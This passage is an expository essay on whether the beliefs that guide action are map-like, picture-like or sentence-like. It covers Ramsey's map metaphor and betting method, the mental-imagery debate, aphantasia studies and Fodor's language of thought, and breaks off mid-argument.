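# Belief as a map: whether the inner states that guide action must be picture-like or explicit

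## What it means for a belief to steer action (1926–1973)

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude a person has whenever they take something to be true. It need not involve a creed, doubt or long reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives ordinary examples, such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. An adult has a vast number of beliefs and can think about only a few at once, but the rest still affect what they do. Somebody who wants coffee and believes that the mug is on the desk will go to the desk.

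In 1929 the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903–1930) expressed this connection with action by calling a belief a map by which we steer. Philosophers still repeat the phrase, though it leaves open what must be in the head of someone who steers by beliefs. A ship's pilot steers by a chart that shows the layout of a coastline, but it is not obvious that beliefs must have a similar layout. Sentences in an inner code might guide action equally well. Or believing might be nothing more than a pattern in what the person does and would do, whatever goes on inside the head. Philosophers debated these options mostly from the 1970s onwards, but Ramsey's papers of 1926 to 1929 already contain material for each of them.

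### Content and vehicle

Any representation has a content and a vehicle. The content is what it represents as being so, for instance that the peak lies north of the river. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that carries the content, such as ink on paper, a pattern of magnetisation on a disk or, if beliefs are inner representations, a brain state. The same content can have very different vehicles. A walker can learn that the peak lies north of the river from a line in a guidebook, a hiking map or an aerial photograph. Much of the dispute about belief concerns which of these, if any, the vehicles of belief resemble.

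The line in the guidebook is a sentence-like vehicle. It consists of separable symbols combined by rules of grammar, and the same symbols in a different order have a different content ("the river lies north of the peak"). Suppose the guidebook gives the distance from river to peak as 15 km and an editor corrects it to 20. Every other line stays the same, even if it is now wrong. Somebody has to work out what else follows from the correction and change those lines too.

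In a map-like representation, such as a hiking map, by contrast, relations among the parts correspond to relations among the things represented, so one change alters many contents at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moving a mountain farther north on a map, which also changes the mountain's distance from the north coast and the direction a hiker must take from it to the oasis.

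A photograph is a picture-like vehicle because its parts stand for parts of a scene and their spatial layout mirrors the scene's. In a snapshot of a kitchen, the patch for the kettle lies next to the patch for the toaster because the kettle stands next to the toaster. The layout can also be functional rather than literal. A computer stores the snapshot as a long string of numbers, and the numbers for neighbouring patches need not sit side by side in the memory chip, but the software treats them as neighbours and so preserves the arrangement. A map need not be a picture in this sense. The London Underground map preserves the order of the stations and the connections between lines, but it distorts the distances and smooths out the bends. The claim that beliefs are map-like is therefore weaker than the claim that they are picture-like.

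Contents also differ in whether they have their own vehicle. A content is explicitly represented when it has a distinct vehicle that the person or system can use without first deriving the content from others. A memorized telephone number is a plausible example. A tacit belief is one that we ascribe to a person who has no separate stored vehicle for it. Most adults could say at once whether a teaspoon is shorter than a front door. It seems right that they already believed the answer yesterday, though hardly anyone can have stored it separately. (Philosophers later gave "explicit" several competing senses; this is the basic one.) Explicitness is distinct from format, but the two interact. On the hiking map, a single arrangement of marks represents both that the peak is north of the river and that the river is south of the peak, so neither content has its own vehicle.

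### What believing might be

There are three broad views of what it is to believe something. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a stored representation with the right content, which the believer can use to draw conclusions and work out how to get what they want. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, such as relying on it in one's plans and being surprised if it turns out false. Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs is to be a creature whose conduct others can predict and explain well by ascribing beliefs to it.

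The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement with an imaginary alien named Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist. Nobody knows what is inside his head, yet many people would still be willing to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. If that judgement should stand whatever is inside his head, then a stored representation is not what makes him a believer. The case does not refute representationalism, since perhaps nothing could behave as Rudolfo does without rich inner representations. But a dispositionalist can accept this and reply that the representations matter only because they produce the behaviour. The two sides disagree about whether the representations or the behaviour is more fundamental to belief. According to the encyclopedia, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept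 the bulk of the representational picture.

### Ramsey's map and its edge

In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), Frank Ramsey distinguished the beliefs of animals from those of people who think in words. His example was a chicken that avoided a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We can say that the chicken believes the caterpillars to be poisonous, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) explains, the mental side of this belief is part of the chicken's outward behaviour. For human beliefs expressed in language, Ramsey adapted an idea of Ludwig Wittgenstein's. On this account, a person believes that *a* stands in the relation *R* to *b* by having names for *a*, *R* and *b* connected in the mind, together with a feeling of belief.

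In the vocabulary set out above, this means the chicken has a disposition and the human being has a sentence-like vehicle. But Ramsey identified beliefs by their causes and effects, not by their wording. He argued that disbelieving something and believing its negation are the same belief because they have the same causal properties, even though the words or feelings involved differ. He therefore had little reason to care about the form of the vehicle when he wrote about the map two years later.

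It appears in the middle of an argument about logic. Ramsey, in *General Propositions and Causality*, a manuscript of 1929 that his friend R. B. Braithwaite edited after his death, asked what a person believes who believes an unrestricted generalisation. "All men are mortal" is the example in Holton and Price (2003), in *Ramsey on Saying and Whistling*. A few years earlier Ramsey had answered that such a generalisation is equivalent to an infinite conjunction. To say that everything is F is to say

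F*a* and F*b* and F*c* and so on, without end.

By 1929 he had rejected this, because he held that a belief is "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". The infinite conjunction would be a map with no edge, and "if we professedly extend it to infinity, it is no longer a map". Nobody could take it in or steer by it: "Our journey is over before we need its ..." So the belief that all men are mortal is not a map that marks every man, past, present and future.

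Ramsey then concluded, in a line quoted in *Epilogue*, a chapter on his pragmatism, that "if it isn't a conjunction, it isn't a proposition at all". He held that a generalisation of this sort is a rule for judging, of the form "If I meet a φ, I shall regard it as a ψ", and not a description of the world. He called such a rule a variable hypothetical. The mathematician Hermann Weyl had proposed a similar idea in 1921, when he compared general statements to bank drafts because they are instructions for making judgements and not yet judgements themselves. Weyl compared a bare statement that something exists to a treasure map that does not show where the treasure is. Ramsey took the connection with action from the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce, whom he had read closely and who held that beliefs guide our actions.

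Ramsey accepted that if general beliefs are rules, two people who differ over one are not asserting contradictory facts. He held that a rule for judging has no negation, though somebody can disagree with it by declining to adopt it. As Price points out, Ramsey thought many sentences express cognitive attitudes without being propositions, so he did not conclude that generalisations are mere noise or expressions of feeling.

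Some rules are better than others. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Ramsey described the mind as working by general habits and proposed judging a habit by how well it leads to truth. For example, a person might habitually conclude, on seeing a yellow toadstool, that it is unwholesome. According to Ramsey, the best degree of confidence for this habit to produce equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

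Ramsey used the map for a narrow purpose, which readers who know only the phrase tend to miss. He wanted to show that a general belief cannot be an endless map, because no one could take in such a map or steer by it. An endless list of sentences would have served him just as well, since no one can read to the end of that either. The map remark requires a belief to be something finite that a creature can take in and act on, but it does not specify the belief's form. Nothing in the passage depends on the vehicle of belief having a spatial layout, or on one change altering many contents at once.

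The map comparison also leaves open how many maps there are. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, develops it using the Melways, the street directory that most drivers in suburban Melbourne once kept in the car. The Melways was excellent for driving but poor for hiking, because it was heavy, showed walking trails patchily and gave almost no information about hills. A sensible person steers by one map on the road and another on the trail. Weatherson thinks that belief works similarly, because what a normal person takes for granted depends on the question they are considering. An economist may use a simple supply-and-demand model when reading the paper but refuse to rely on it when money is at stake.

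But he adds a character called Stubbie, who uses the street directory for hiking and the simple model for everything. Stubbie is irrational, but he still has beliefs. So the rule that people should change maps to suit the task is mostly part of an account of how they ought to believe, and does not follow from what belief is.

### Belief and desire: expected utility

A person needs a destination as well as a map to decide which way to go. Similarly, the belief that it will rain leads a person to take an umbrella only if that person would rather stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep off the rain. An account of how a belief steers action must therefore explain how it combines with what the agent wants, and how much difference it makes if the agent is only fairly sure that the belief is true.

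The standard answer is the theory of expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent:

EU(option) = P(outcome 1) × V(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2) × V(outcome 2) + …

P is the agent's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the outcome will occur if the agent takes the option, and V is how much the agent values the outcome. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, dislikes getting soaked and mildly dislikes carrying things.

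| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 8 | 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 |

According to the theory, the first commuter should take the umbrella. A second commuter with the same likes and dislikes, who thinks rain only 10 per cent likely, gets 7.9 for taking it and 9.0 for leaving it, and so should leave it. The tipping point is a probability of two ninths, about 22 per cent. So if an observer knows what the outcomes are worth to a commuter, and the commuter follows the theory, the observer can tell from the choice whether the commuter thinks rain is more or less likely than that.

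### Measuring belief by choice

In "Truth and Probability" Ramsey turned this observation into a method of measurement. He wanted to know what it means to believe something to a certain degree, and he did not trust introspection to tell him. Firmer beliefs might come with stronger feelings, but he wrote, "I personally cannot recognize any such feelings," and he argued that the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with no feeling at all. He therefore measured belief by its effects on action.

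The old way to test how strongly a person believes something is to offer a bet. Ramsey thought this basically sound but too crude, because a person's response also depends on how much they like betting and how much the money matters to them, and an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one. He therefore replaced sums of money with outcomes of any kind that the agent cares about. But nobody had a scale for how much an agent cares about outcomes. One could infer either the agent's beliefs or these values from the other, but at the start both are unknown.

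Ramsey broke the circle with a proposition whose truth does not matter to the agent in itself; he called such a proposition ethically neutral. Let it be that a coin in another room has landed heads, and let there be two prizes, a weekend by the sea and a book token, of which the agent prefers the weekend. Offer a choice between two gambles:

- the weekend if heads, the token if tails;
- the token if heads, the weekend if tails.

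If the agent does not mind which gamble they get, they must regard heads as exactly as likely as tails. Let P be the degree of belief in heads, and *a* and *b* the unknown values of the prizes. Indifference means that P*a* + (1 − P)*b* = P*b* + (1 − P)*a*, which simplifies to (2P − 1)(*a* − *b*) = 0. Since the agent prefers one prize to the other, *a* and *b* differ, so P must be 0.5, however large *a* and *b* are. This assumes that the agent's degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1, an assumption that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* makes explicit.

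Once we have one even-chance proposition, we can construct a scale of value. We can assign 10 to the best outcome under consideration and 0 to the worst. An outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as an even-chance gamble between those two is worth 5. One exactly as good as an even-chance gamble between the 5 and the 10 is worth 7.5, and by continuing to halve the gaps we can locate the outcome worth 7 as closely as we like. Ramsey's own definition is slightly more general. The step in value from β up to α equals the step from δ up to γ if the agent is indifferent between "α if heads, δ if tails" and "β if heads, γ if tails". The choice of 0 and 10 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Ratios of differences in value don't depend on that choice, and the next step uses only these ratios.

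For any proposition *p*, suppose the agent is indifferent between a certain outcome worth 7 and a gamble that yields an outcome worth 10 if *p* is true and one worth 0 if it is false. Then 7 = 10P + 0(1 − P), where P is the agent's degree of belief in *p*, so P = 0.7. In general, if α for certain is exactly as good as "β if *p*, γ if not", the degree of belief in *p* is (α − γ)/(β − γ). This ratio does not depend on the scale's zero point or unit. If all the values are doubled and increased by 30, they become 44, 50 and 30, which again give 14/20, or 0.7.

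Ramsey gave the example of a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one of the roads is probably right, sets off along it, and then sees somebody far across the fields who could give directions. The longest detour the traveller would make to ask measures their doubt about the road. Suppose arriving at the right place is worth 10 and arriving at the wrong place is worth 0. If the traveller would accept a detour that reduces the value of the trip by 3, but no more, then asking is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Carrying on must also be worth 7, so the traveller is 0.7 sure of the road.

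All this rests on the psychological assumption that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. Ramsey knew this was not strictly true but defended it as a useful approximation. He also sketched the conditions a person's preferences must meet for the procedure to work. This sketch was the beginning of what later writers call a representation theorem.

The method assigns a number to a belief without any information about the inner state that carries it. One traveller might have an inner map of the district, another might be repeating a friend's directions in words, and a third might have neither but feel a strong inclination to go left. All three could turn aside at the same distance, and each would then score 0.7. This makes the method useful for comparing agents whose insides are unknown, including Rudolfo, but limits its use for finding out what a belief is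 made of.

Weatherson illustrates the limitation with two baseball fans, who choose between a bet that pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win the World Series this year and a bet that pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 does. The Red Sox won in 2004. Sully takes that as settled, sees that the $60 bet cannot do worse, and picks it. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead, concludes that 2004 is very likely right, and picks the same bet. A follower of Ramsey can reply that the two men might well choose differently if offered bets on the 2004 result itself. That would not satisfy Weatherson, because he thinks a belief is something a person is willing to use as a starting point in deliberation. If people were perfectly rational, we could often infer their starting points from their decisions. But real people are not, and their starting points can differ greatly from what their choices suggest.

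### From disposition to structure: Armstrong

Braithwaite, who was close to Ramsey, argued in 1932–33 that believing something involves being disposed to act as if it were true, and this became the traditional form of dispositionalism. Its best-known difficulty, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm in 1957, arises if the aim is to define belief wholly in terms of outward behaviour. People who believe that it will rain take umbrellas only if they have certain desires and further beliefs, so a definition of that belief has to mention the desires and beliefs it was supposed to explain away.

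Ramsey's method is less vulnerable to this objection because it works out the agent's values and degrees of belief together from a whole pattern of preferences, rather than defining each belief on its own. But it assumes that the agent understands each gamble and believes the prizes will follow as promised, so the agent must already have some beliefs before the measurement starts.

In other cases, a person's belief may never show in their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a recently paralysed person, a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong, and an American who never travels and believes that there is at least one church in Nice. A dispositionalist can fairly answer that the Muscovite would speak up if it were safe, and that even good laws in physics hold only when other things are equal. But this answer raises the question of what is present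 in the Muscovite while the belief doesn't show.

In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher who held that mental states are physical states of the brain, developed Ramsey's map metaphor into a theory. He argued that a belief about a particular matter of fact, such as the belief that this toadstool is yellow, is a structure in the believer's mind that represents or "maps" reality. A person's particular beliefs together form one large, patchy and partly mistaken map. Armstrong held that an idle thought may have the same sort of structure, but differs from a belief because the person does not use it to guide action.

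He treated general beliefs differently, as dispositions to extend the map. Someone who believes that yellow toadstools are unwholesome is disposed to add "this one is unwholesome" to the map when "this one is yellow" goes onto it, and does not have a separate mark for every yellow toadstool in the world. This account restates Ramsey's rule for judging as a fact about causes in the believer's mind, and it explains how a finite mind can hold a belief that applies to unlimited cases. If the general belief were just another item on the map, something else would still have to apply it to the toadstool in front of the person, and that would itself be a disposition or a rule.

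The account is less convincing when a person's disposition conflicts with his opinion. A man with a phobia may find himself thinking "this one is dangerous" whenever he sees a spider, while sincerely denying that spiders are dangerous. He has the disposition to extend the map, but it is doubtful that he has the general belief. Armstrong could reply that the man's sincere denial also shows a contrary disposition, but then something has to determine which disposition counts as his belief.

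As defined earlier, a vehicle is map-like only if its internal relations correspond to relations among the things it represents, so that one change alters many contents. Armstrong's claim that particular beliefs are structures that represent reality does not entail that they are map-like, since inner sentences would also be structures that represent reality. A paper map also needs a reader, and a reader consulting a map inside the head would need beliefs of its own. Armstrong replied that beliefs, unlike paper maps, carry their interpretation within themselves and depend on no convention or reader. If so, resemblance to a paper map cannot be what makes a belief represent the world.

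## Whether a representation has to be like a picture (from 1971)

Armstrong's point that beliefs need no reader was about what gives a belief its content. It leaves open the form of the brain state that carries the content, which could be laid out like a picture even if nothing reads it. Introspection offers some support for pictures, since many people seem to see their kitchen when they think about it. In the 1970s psychologists looked for better evidence by measuring how long people take to answer questions. They studied mental images, not beliefs, and a person can picture an island without believing that it exists. But if any of the inner states people use are laid out like pictures, mental images are the most likely candidates.

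### Turning shapes and scanning maps

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed a rigid arm made of ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, at orientations 0 to 180 degrees apart. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". The mirror images prevented them from answering by spotting a single distinctive feature.

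The time people took to answer "same" correctly rose in a straight line with the angle, from about one second at 0 degrees to between four and six seconds at 180, depending on the person. Shepard and Metzler put the average rate of rotation at roughly 60 degrees per second. All the subjects said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could not turn it faster than a certain speed.

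Half of the "same" pairs differed by a rotation in the plane of the page, like a photograph turned on a table. The rest differed by a rotation in depth, which changes the drawing in more complicated ways because some faces of the cubes come into view while others disappear. People took no longer to judge the pairs rotated in depth. If they had been mentally turning something like the flat drawing, they should have found those pairs harder, so they were probably working with a representation of the solid object.

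The result was awkward for the new field of cognitive science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it suggested analogue representations matter in thinking, while the field took the digital computer as its model of the mind. There is no obvious reason why a computer that stores shapes as strings of symbols should take longer when the angle is larger.

Stephen Kosslyn, a psychologist, looked for a similar effect of distance. He had found that people take longer to shift their attention from the motor of an imagined speedboat to its anchor than to its nearer porthole. But more parts of the boat lie between the motor and the anchor, so people might have been working through a longer list. Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, first separated the two explanations with rows of letters. Greater distance and more intervening letters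 each increased the time people took.

They then asked eleven students to memorise a map of a fictional island with a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, sand and grass. The students redrew the map until every location was within 0.64 cm of its true place. The distances within the 21 possible pairs of locations all differed by at least half a centimetre. In each trial, a student pictured the map, focused on one place and heard the name of another. If the second place was on the map, the student imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when the speck arrived. Average times rose linearly with distance, with a correlation of .97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

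A control group learned the same map and focused on the first place, but only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second place was on the map. Their times were almost unrelated to distance (a correlation of .09). Kosslyn and his co-authors concluded that distance matters only when people scan an image. If people had been searching an abstract list that marked distances, they argued, distance should have affected the control group's times too.

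### Kosslyn's array and Pylyshyn's lights

Kosslyn's definition of a "depictive" representation, which the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (2002) quotes at length in *Mental imagery*, compares it to an array in a computer. Kosslyn did not claim that the brain literally contains a small picture of an island. In a grid, the hut might fill one cell and the well another, thirty cells to the right. As with the stored snapshot of the kitchen, the layout is functional, meaning that two cells are neighbours if the processes that read the grid go from one to the other in a single step. Distance is the number of steps, so if each step takes the same time, scanning from the hut to a place sixty cells away takes twice as long as scanning to the well. An array also settles details that a sentence can leave open, because nobody can enter a shape in the grid without giving it a size and an orientation.

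Pylyshyn, who had attacked picture theories since 1973, thought that such a "functional space" explains nothing. A program can fetch any cell in a computer's array at any time, so no two cells are adjacent in themselves. The theorist adds the rule that a scan must pass through the cells in between, and could just as well add it to a list of sentences. A scan from the hut to the well would then have to visit every place whose name comes between them on the list. On a real surface, the laws of physics would make a scan pass through the points in between. He therefore thought that picture theorists had to choose between a literal spatial display in the brain and a stipulated rule that would work with any format.

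Pylyshyn's own explanation of the island experiment was that people use tacit knowledge, which they may be unable to put into words. When asked to imagine scanning a map, they draw on what it is like to look across a real one and reproduce as much of that as they can, including the time it would take. Pylyshyn compared this with imagining a performance of the *Minute Waltz*. If the imagined performance did not last about a minute, we would conclude that the person had not done what we asked. The minute comes from what they know about the piece, so it is not evidence about the format of the image.

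He also proposed testing whether an effect changes with the instructions, as it should if it comes from people's beliefs about the task but not if it comes from a fixed feature of the mental machinery. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed subjects a map with lights at the target places, where one light went off whenever another came on. The subjects then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next place lit up. The time they took was unrelated to the distance between the places. In a second experiment, people focused on one place and then gave the compass direction to it from another. This required them to attend to the second place, but distance again made no difference.

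These results count against the idea that attention must always cross the space between two points of an image. They do not show that the students in the island experiment were acting out what they knew, since someone with a real inner array might be able to jump across it when the task does not call for a scan. Kosslyn took the control group's result to show that distance matters only when people use an image, but it also fits Pylyshyn's view that distance matters only when the instructions invite people to imagine a journey. None of the students guessed the hypothesis, but that does not help Kosslyn, because the tacit knowledge Pylyshyn has in mind is about what seeing is like, not about psychology.

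Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker found a result that seemed harder to explain by tacit knowledge. Their subjects took longer to judge whether an arrow pointed at a dot when the dot was farther away, as the subjects had predicted. But they were also slow at the shortest distance, which they had not predicted. Pylyshyn replied that this delay probably came from a separate mechanism, such as crowding of attention. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) objected that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation and that Pylyshyn's own theory was unclear. The second objection is fair, because Pylyshyn defended the hypothesis that imagery uses the same format as other reasoning but admitted that he did not believe it "in my heart of hearts" and was using it to challenge his opponents.

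Later, Borst and Kosslyn (2008) compared how fast people scanned mental images with how fast they scanned things they could see, and found that the rates were highly correlated. This is good evidence that imagery and perception have something in common, but weaker evidence that mental images are picture-like, because Pylyshyn accepted that imagery and perception might share mechanisms and suggested that the shared representations could be symbolic in both cases.

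Pylyshyn conceded that tacit knowledge probably does not explain mental rotation. He argued instead that the effect does not depend on the format of the representation, since nothing in the head literally turns and a system could repeatedly describe the figure at a slightly different angle until it matched the other one. He also doubted that people rotate a rigid image as a whole. Eye-movement recordings by Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter showed people looking back and forth between the two figures to check particular features, and in Pylyshyn's own experiments the apparent speed of rotation depended on how complex the figure was.

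### Anderson's mimicry argument

The psychologist John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that experiments of this kind could never settle the dispute. A theorist cannot predict behaviour from a format without also specifying the processes that operate on it, and with suitable processes, different formats can yield the same predictions.

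His proof starts with a picture model that has three stages. E encodes a stimulus S as an inner picture, T transforms the picture, and D turns the result into a response, so the response is D(T(E(S))). Now let *f* be a translation that turns each inner picture into its own set of sentence-like statements, and let *f*⁻¹ be the translation back. We can build a rival model that has statements wherever the first has pictures (the operations run from right to left):

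- E\* = *f*E
- T\* = *f*T*f*⁻¹
- D\* = D*f*⁻¹

The rival's response is D*f*⁻¹*f*T*f*⁻¹*f*E(S). Each *f*⁻¹*f* cancels, leaving D(T(E(S))), which is the picture model's response. The rival's steps also correspond to the picture model's, so it will match the response times if it can carry out each step in the same time.

The rival model may seem to rely on pictures after all, because T\* turns the statements back into a picture, transforms the picture and translates the result. Anderson replied that this only guarantees that some suitable process exists, and that there is usually a simpler one. His example is a task in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is a normal R or a mirror image. In the picture model, a grid of ones and zeros turns by a small angle at a time until the letter is upright. In the sentence-like model, statements describe the letter's lines and their angles,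 and the process changes the numbers for the angles by a small amount at a time. In both models, a larger tilt takes longer. Anderson argued that assuming the numbers change slowly is no more arbitrary than assuming the grid turns slowly.

Anderson accepted that successful prediction is evidence, but only for a format combined with the processes that use it. So even if the picture theorists predicted the results and their opponents adjusted their theory afterwards, that alone would not show that the format is picture-like. Shepard and Metzler's straight line is evidence for a gradual process, and both models of the tilted letter include one.

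Anderson did think other evidence, such as evidence about efficiency, might narrow the options. Suppose people match complex pictures as quickly as simple ones but slow down when they match complex verbal material. If the mind used a single format, it would have to be working below its capacity on the verbal task, which would be strange. This result could show that the mind uses two formats, but not that either is pictorial. He thought showing that would require decisive physiological evidence, such as a grid of data on the surface of the brain that corresponded to a picture of an object.

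### Looking in the brain

The idea is plausible because the early visual areas of the brain roughly preserve the layout of the retina, so neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring points in view. According to Pylyshyn (2003), picture theories explain the scanning results by assuming that a mental image rests on a spatial pattern of activity on this cortex, and that the visual system then interprets this pattern. This claim is stronger than the one about a functional array, and easier to test. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis thought knowledge of the brain was crucial to settling the debate.

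Pylyshyn thought the imaging evidence did not support the conclusion even if every finding was correct. Activity in visual cortex during imagery would show only that imagery and vision share machinery. Showing that the layout matters would also require evidence that the brain uses it, for instance that scanning farther across an image takes more time because activity travels farther across the cortex. A flat pattern also fits poorly with the finding that people mentally rotate objects in depth as quickly as in the plane of the page.

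Pylyshyn's evidence on movement is more relevant to the debate about what guides action. People's eyes can smoothly follow a moving object, even one that is partly hidden, but not one they imagine. When people reach for an imagined object, their hand speed and grip opening differ from those of a real reach and resemble those of a mime. So mental images do not guide the eyes and hands the way sight does.

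### People who report no images

Some people report that they cannot form visual images at all, a condition called aphantasia. *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?* (2023) puts the proportion at about 3 to 5 per cent of the population. If people solved rotation problems by inspecting a conscious picture, those with aphantasia should do badly at them.

In *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) gave a large group of people with aphantasia two rotation tasks, one with block shapes and one with human figures. The aphantasia group was slower than the controls on both tasks but more accurate. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) found a similar pattern across the literature. People with aphantasia were as accurate as controls or more so, and often took longer to respond.

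One patient's results suggest how this is possible. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (2023) describes a rotation test taken by MX, a man who suddenly lost the ability to picture faces and places. Ten matched controls showed the usual rise in response time with angle. MX's times rose with angle up to 40 degrees and then stayed almost flat until 160. He was slower overall but just as accurate, and he said he had compared the angles between the objects by eye. The straight line that Shepard and Metzler found therefore reflects one way of doing the task, and other ways also work.

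Besides rotating objects mentally, people with aphantasia can judge how absent things look, sound or feel. *Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia* (2026) compared 48 people with aphantasia and 95 without on this task. Those with aphantasia were again generally slower but more accurate. After a correction for the trade-off between speed and accuracy, they did better than the others on questions about touch. But it is uncertain how far the task measures imagery, because people may be able to solve it without any.

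People could still be using picture-like representations that they are not conscious of. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) discusses an experiment in which Liu and Bartolomeo asked people to imagine pairs of objects, faces and spatial layouts and make judgements about them. Those with aphantasia were as accurate as the others, but slower on everything except the spatial questions. Liu and Bartolomeo suggested that people with aphantasia form images but don't consciously experience them. In *Aphantasia reimagined*, Phillips argues instead that many of them lack images of what objects look like but keep their spatial imagery, which they use in these tasks. Their normal speed on the spatial questions fits Phillips's account well, but does not rule out Liu and Bartolomeo's.

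People can apparently work out where things are without consciously picturing them. In *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* (2024), participants with aphantasia reported much more difficulty than controls in recalling their own past, but no more difficulty in finding their way around. These are self-reports, and a navigation test would be better evidence.

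## Whether a belief has to be stored explicitly (1975–1990)

Pylyshyn suggested that imagery and vision might share representations that are symbolic rather than picture-like. This idea fitted a broader theory from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), that thinking takes place in an inner language, often called Mentalese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, Mentalese has words that combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and their arrangement. Someone who has Mentalese sentences meaning that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale can derive a third, meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal. Mentalese is not English or any other spoken language, and people cannot observe it by introspection. Fodor allowed that images might exist alongside it.

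This theory implies that beliefs have sentence-like vehicles. Its simplest form also implies that each belief has its own stored sentence, which is a separate claim and much harder to defend.

### Sentences in the head

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor originally argued that the only remotely plausible models of thinking treated it as computation, and that computation needs a language-like medium. Since "remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all", he concluded that psychologists were provisionally committed to an inner language. The argument would lose its force if somebody produced a plausible model without one.

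The theory was appealing partly because computers show how a physical object can reason. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, considers somebody who believes that *p* and that if *p* then *q*, and so comes to believe that *q*. The first two beliefs logically imply the third, but that alone does not explain how they cause it. A computer can use a process that responds only to the form of sentences, not to their meaning. Whenever it finds "if *p* then *q*" together with "*p*", it writes "*q*". This process never leads from true sentences to a false one. If the brain stores sentences and has processes of this kind, one belief can cause another that follows from it.

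Fodor argued that the inner sentences of Mentalese affect the course of thought without anyone having to read or understand them, much as Armstrong had argued about inner maps. He also held that nobody learns Mentalese, because he thought people can only learn a language if they already have one. Removing the need for a reader doesn't explain how a brain state comes to mean anything, and Fodor admitted in 1985 that nobody had an adequate account of that.

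The philosopher Hartry Field turned to inner sentences to solve a different problem. Beliefs are about things, and the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano had doubted that physical facts could explain this. In "Mental Representation" (1978), Field argued that if people literally have beliefs, and if everything is physical, then something physical must make it true that they have them. He proposed that this was a system of sentences in the physical structure of the organism. A sentence in the brain is a concrete object, so it can have causes and effects.

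Crane agrees that contents can have effects only through something in the thinker, but points out that this need not be a sentence. He thinks the case for sentences also depends on what thoughts have in common. The thought that Alf is hairy has something in common with the thought that Harold is hairy, so the inner states behind them plausibly share a part too.

Fodor's account of belief can be put as a formula:

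A person believes that *p* if and only if they stand in the belief relation to a mental representation that means that *p*.

Someone who hopes for rain and someone who fears it have representations with the same meaning but relate to them differently. Following the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, writers often say that someone who believes it will rain has a sentence with that meaning in a "belief box". The box stands for a functional role, meaning the typical causes and effects that make a representation a belief, and need not be a single place in the brain. A sentence in the belief box serves as a premise in reasoning and combines with desires to produce action.

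### Productivity and systematicity

In the 1980s psychologists developed connectionist networks, the kind of rival that Fodor had said was missing. Such a network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. A unit typically adds up the activity that reaches it and changes state if the total passes a threshold. The network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, and it never stores or transforms sentences.

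In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind could not be a network of this kind. They agreed with the connectionists that thinkers have inner representations, but disagreed about whether these representations have meaningful parts and whether mental processes respond to those parts.

To show the difference, they compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes sentences on a tape, and whenever a sentence of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The sentence "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the same rule works for "C and D" or for much longer sentences of that form. The other machine is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A and B" causes activity in a node labelled "A". The first node has no parts, although its label does, and changing the labels would not change how the network behaves. The network also needs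 a separate connection to infer C from "C and D".

Their first argument was an old one from linguistics, about productivity:

1. People can, in principle, think indefinitely many different thoughts.
2. A finite brain can have only finitely many basic representations.
3. So people must be able to build new representations by combining old ones, and the meaning of the result must depend on its parts and how they are arranged.
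4. A system of representations that works like this is a language of thought.

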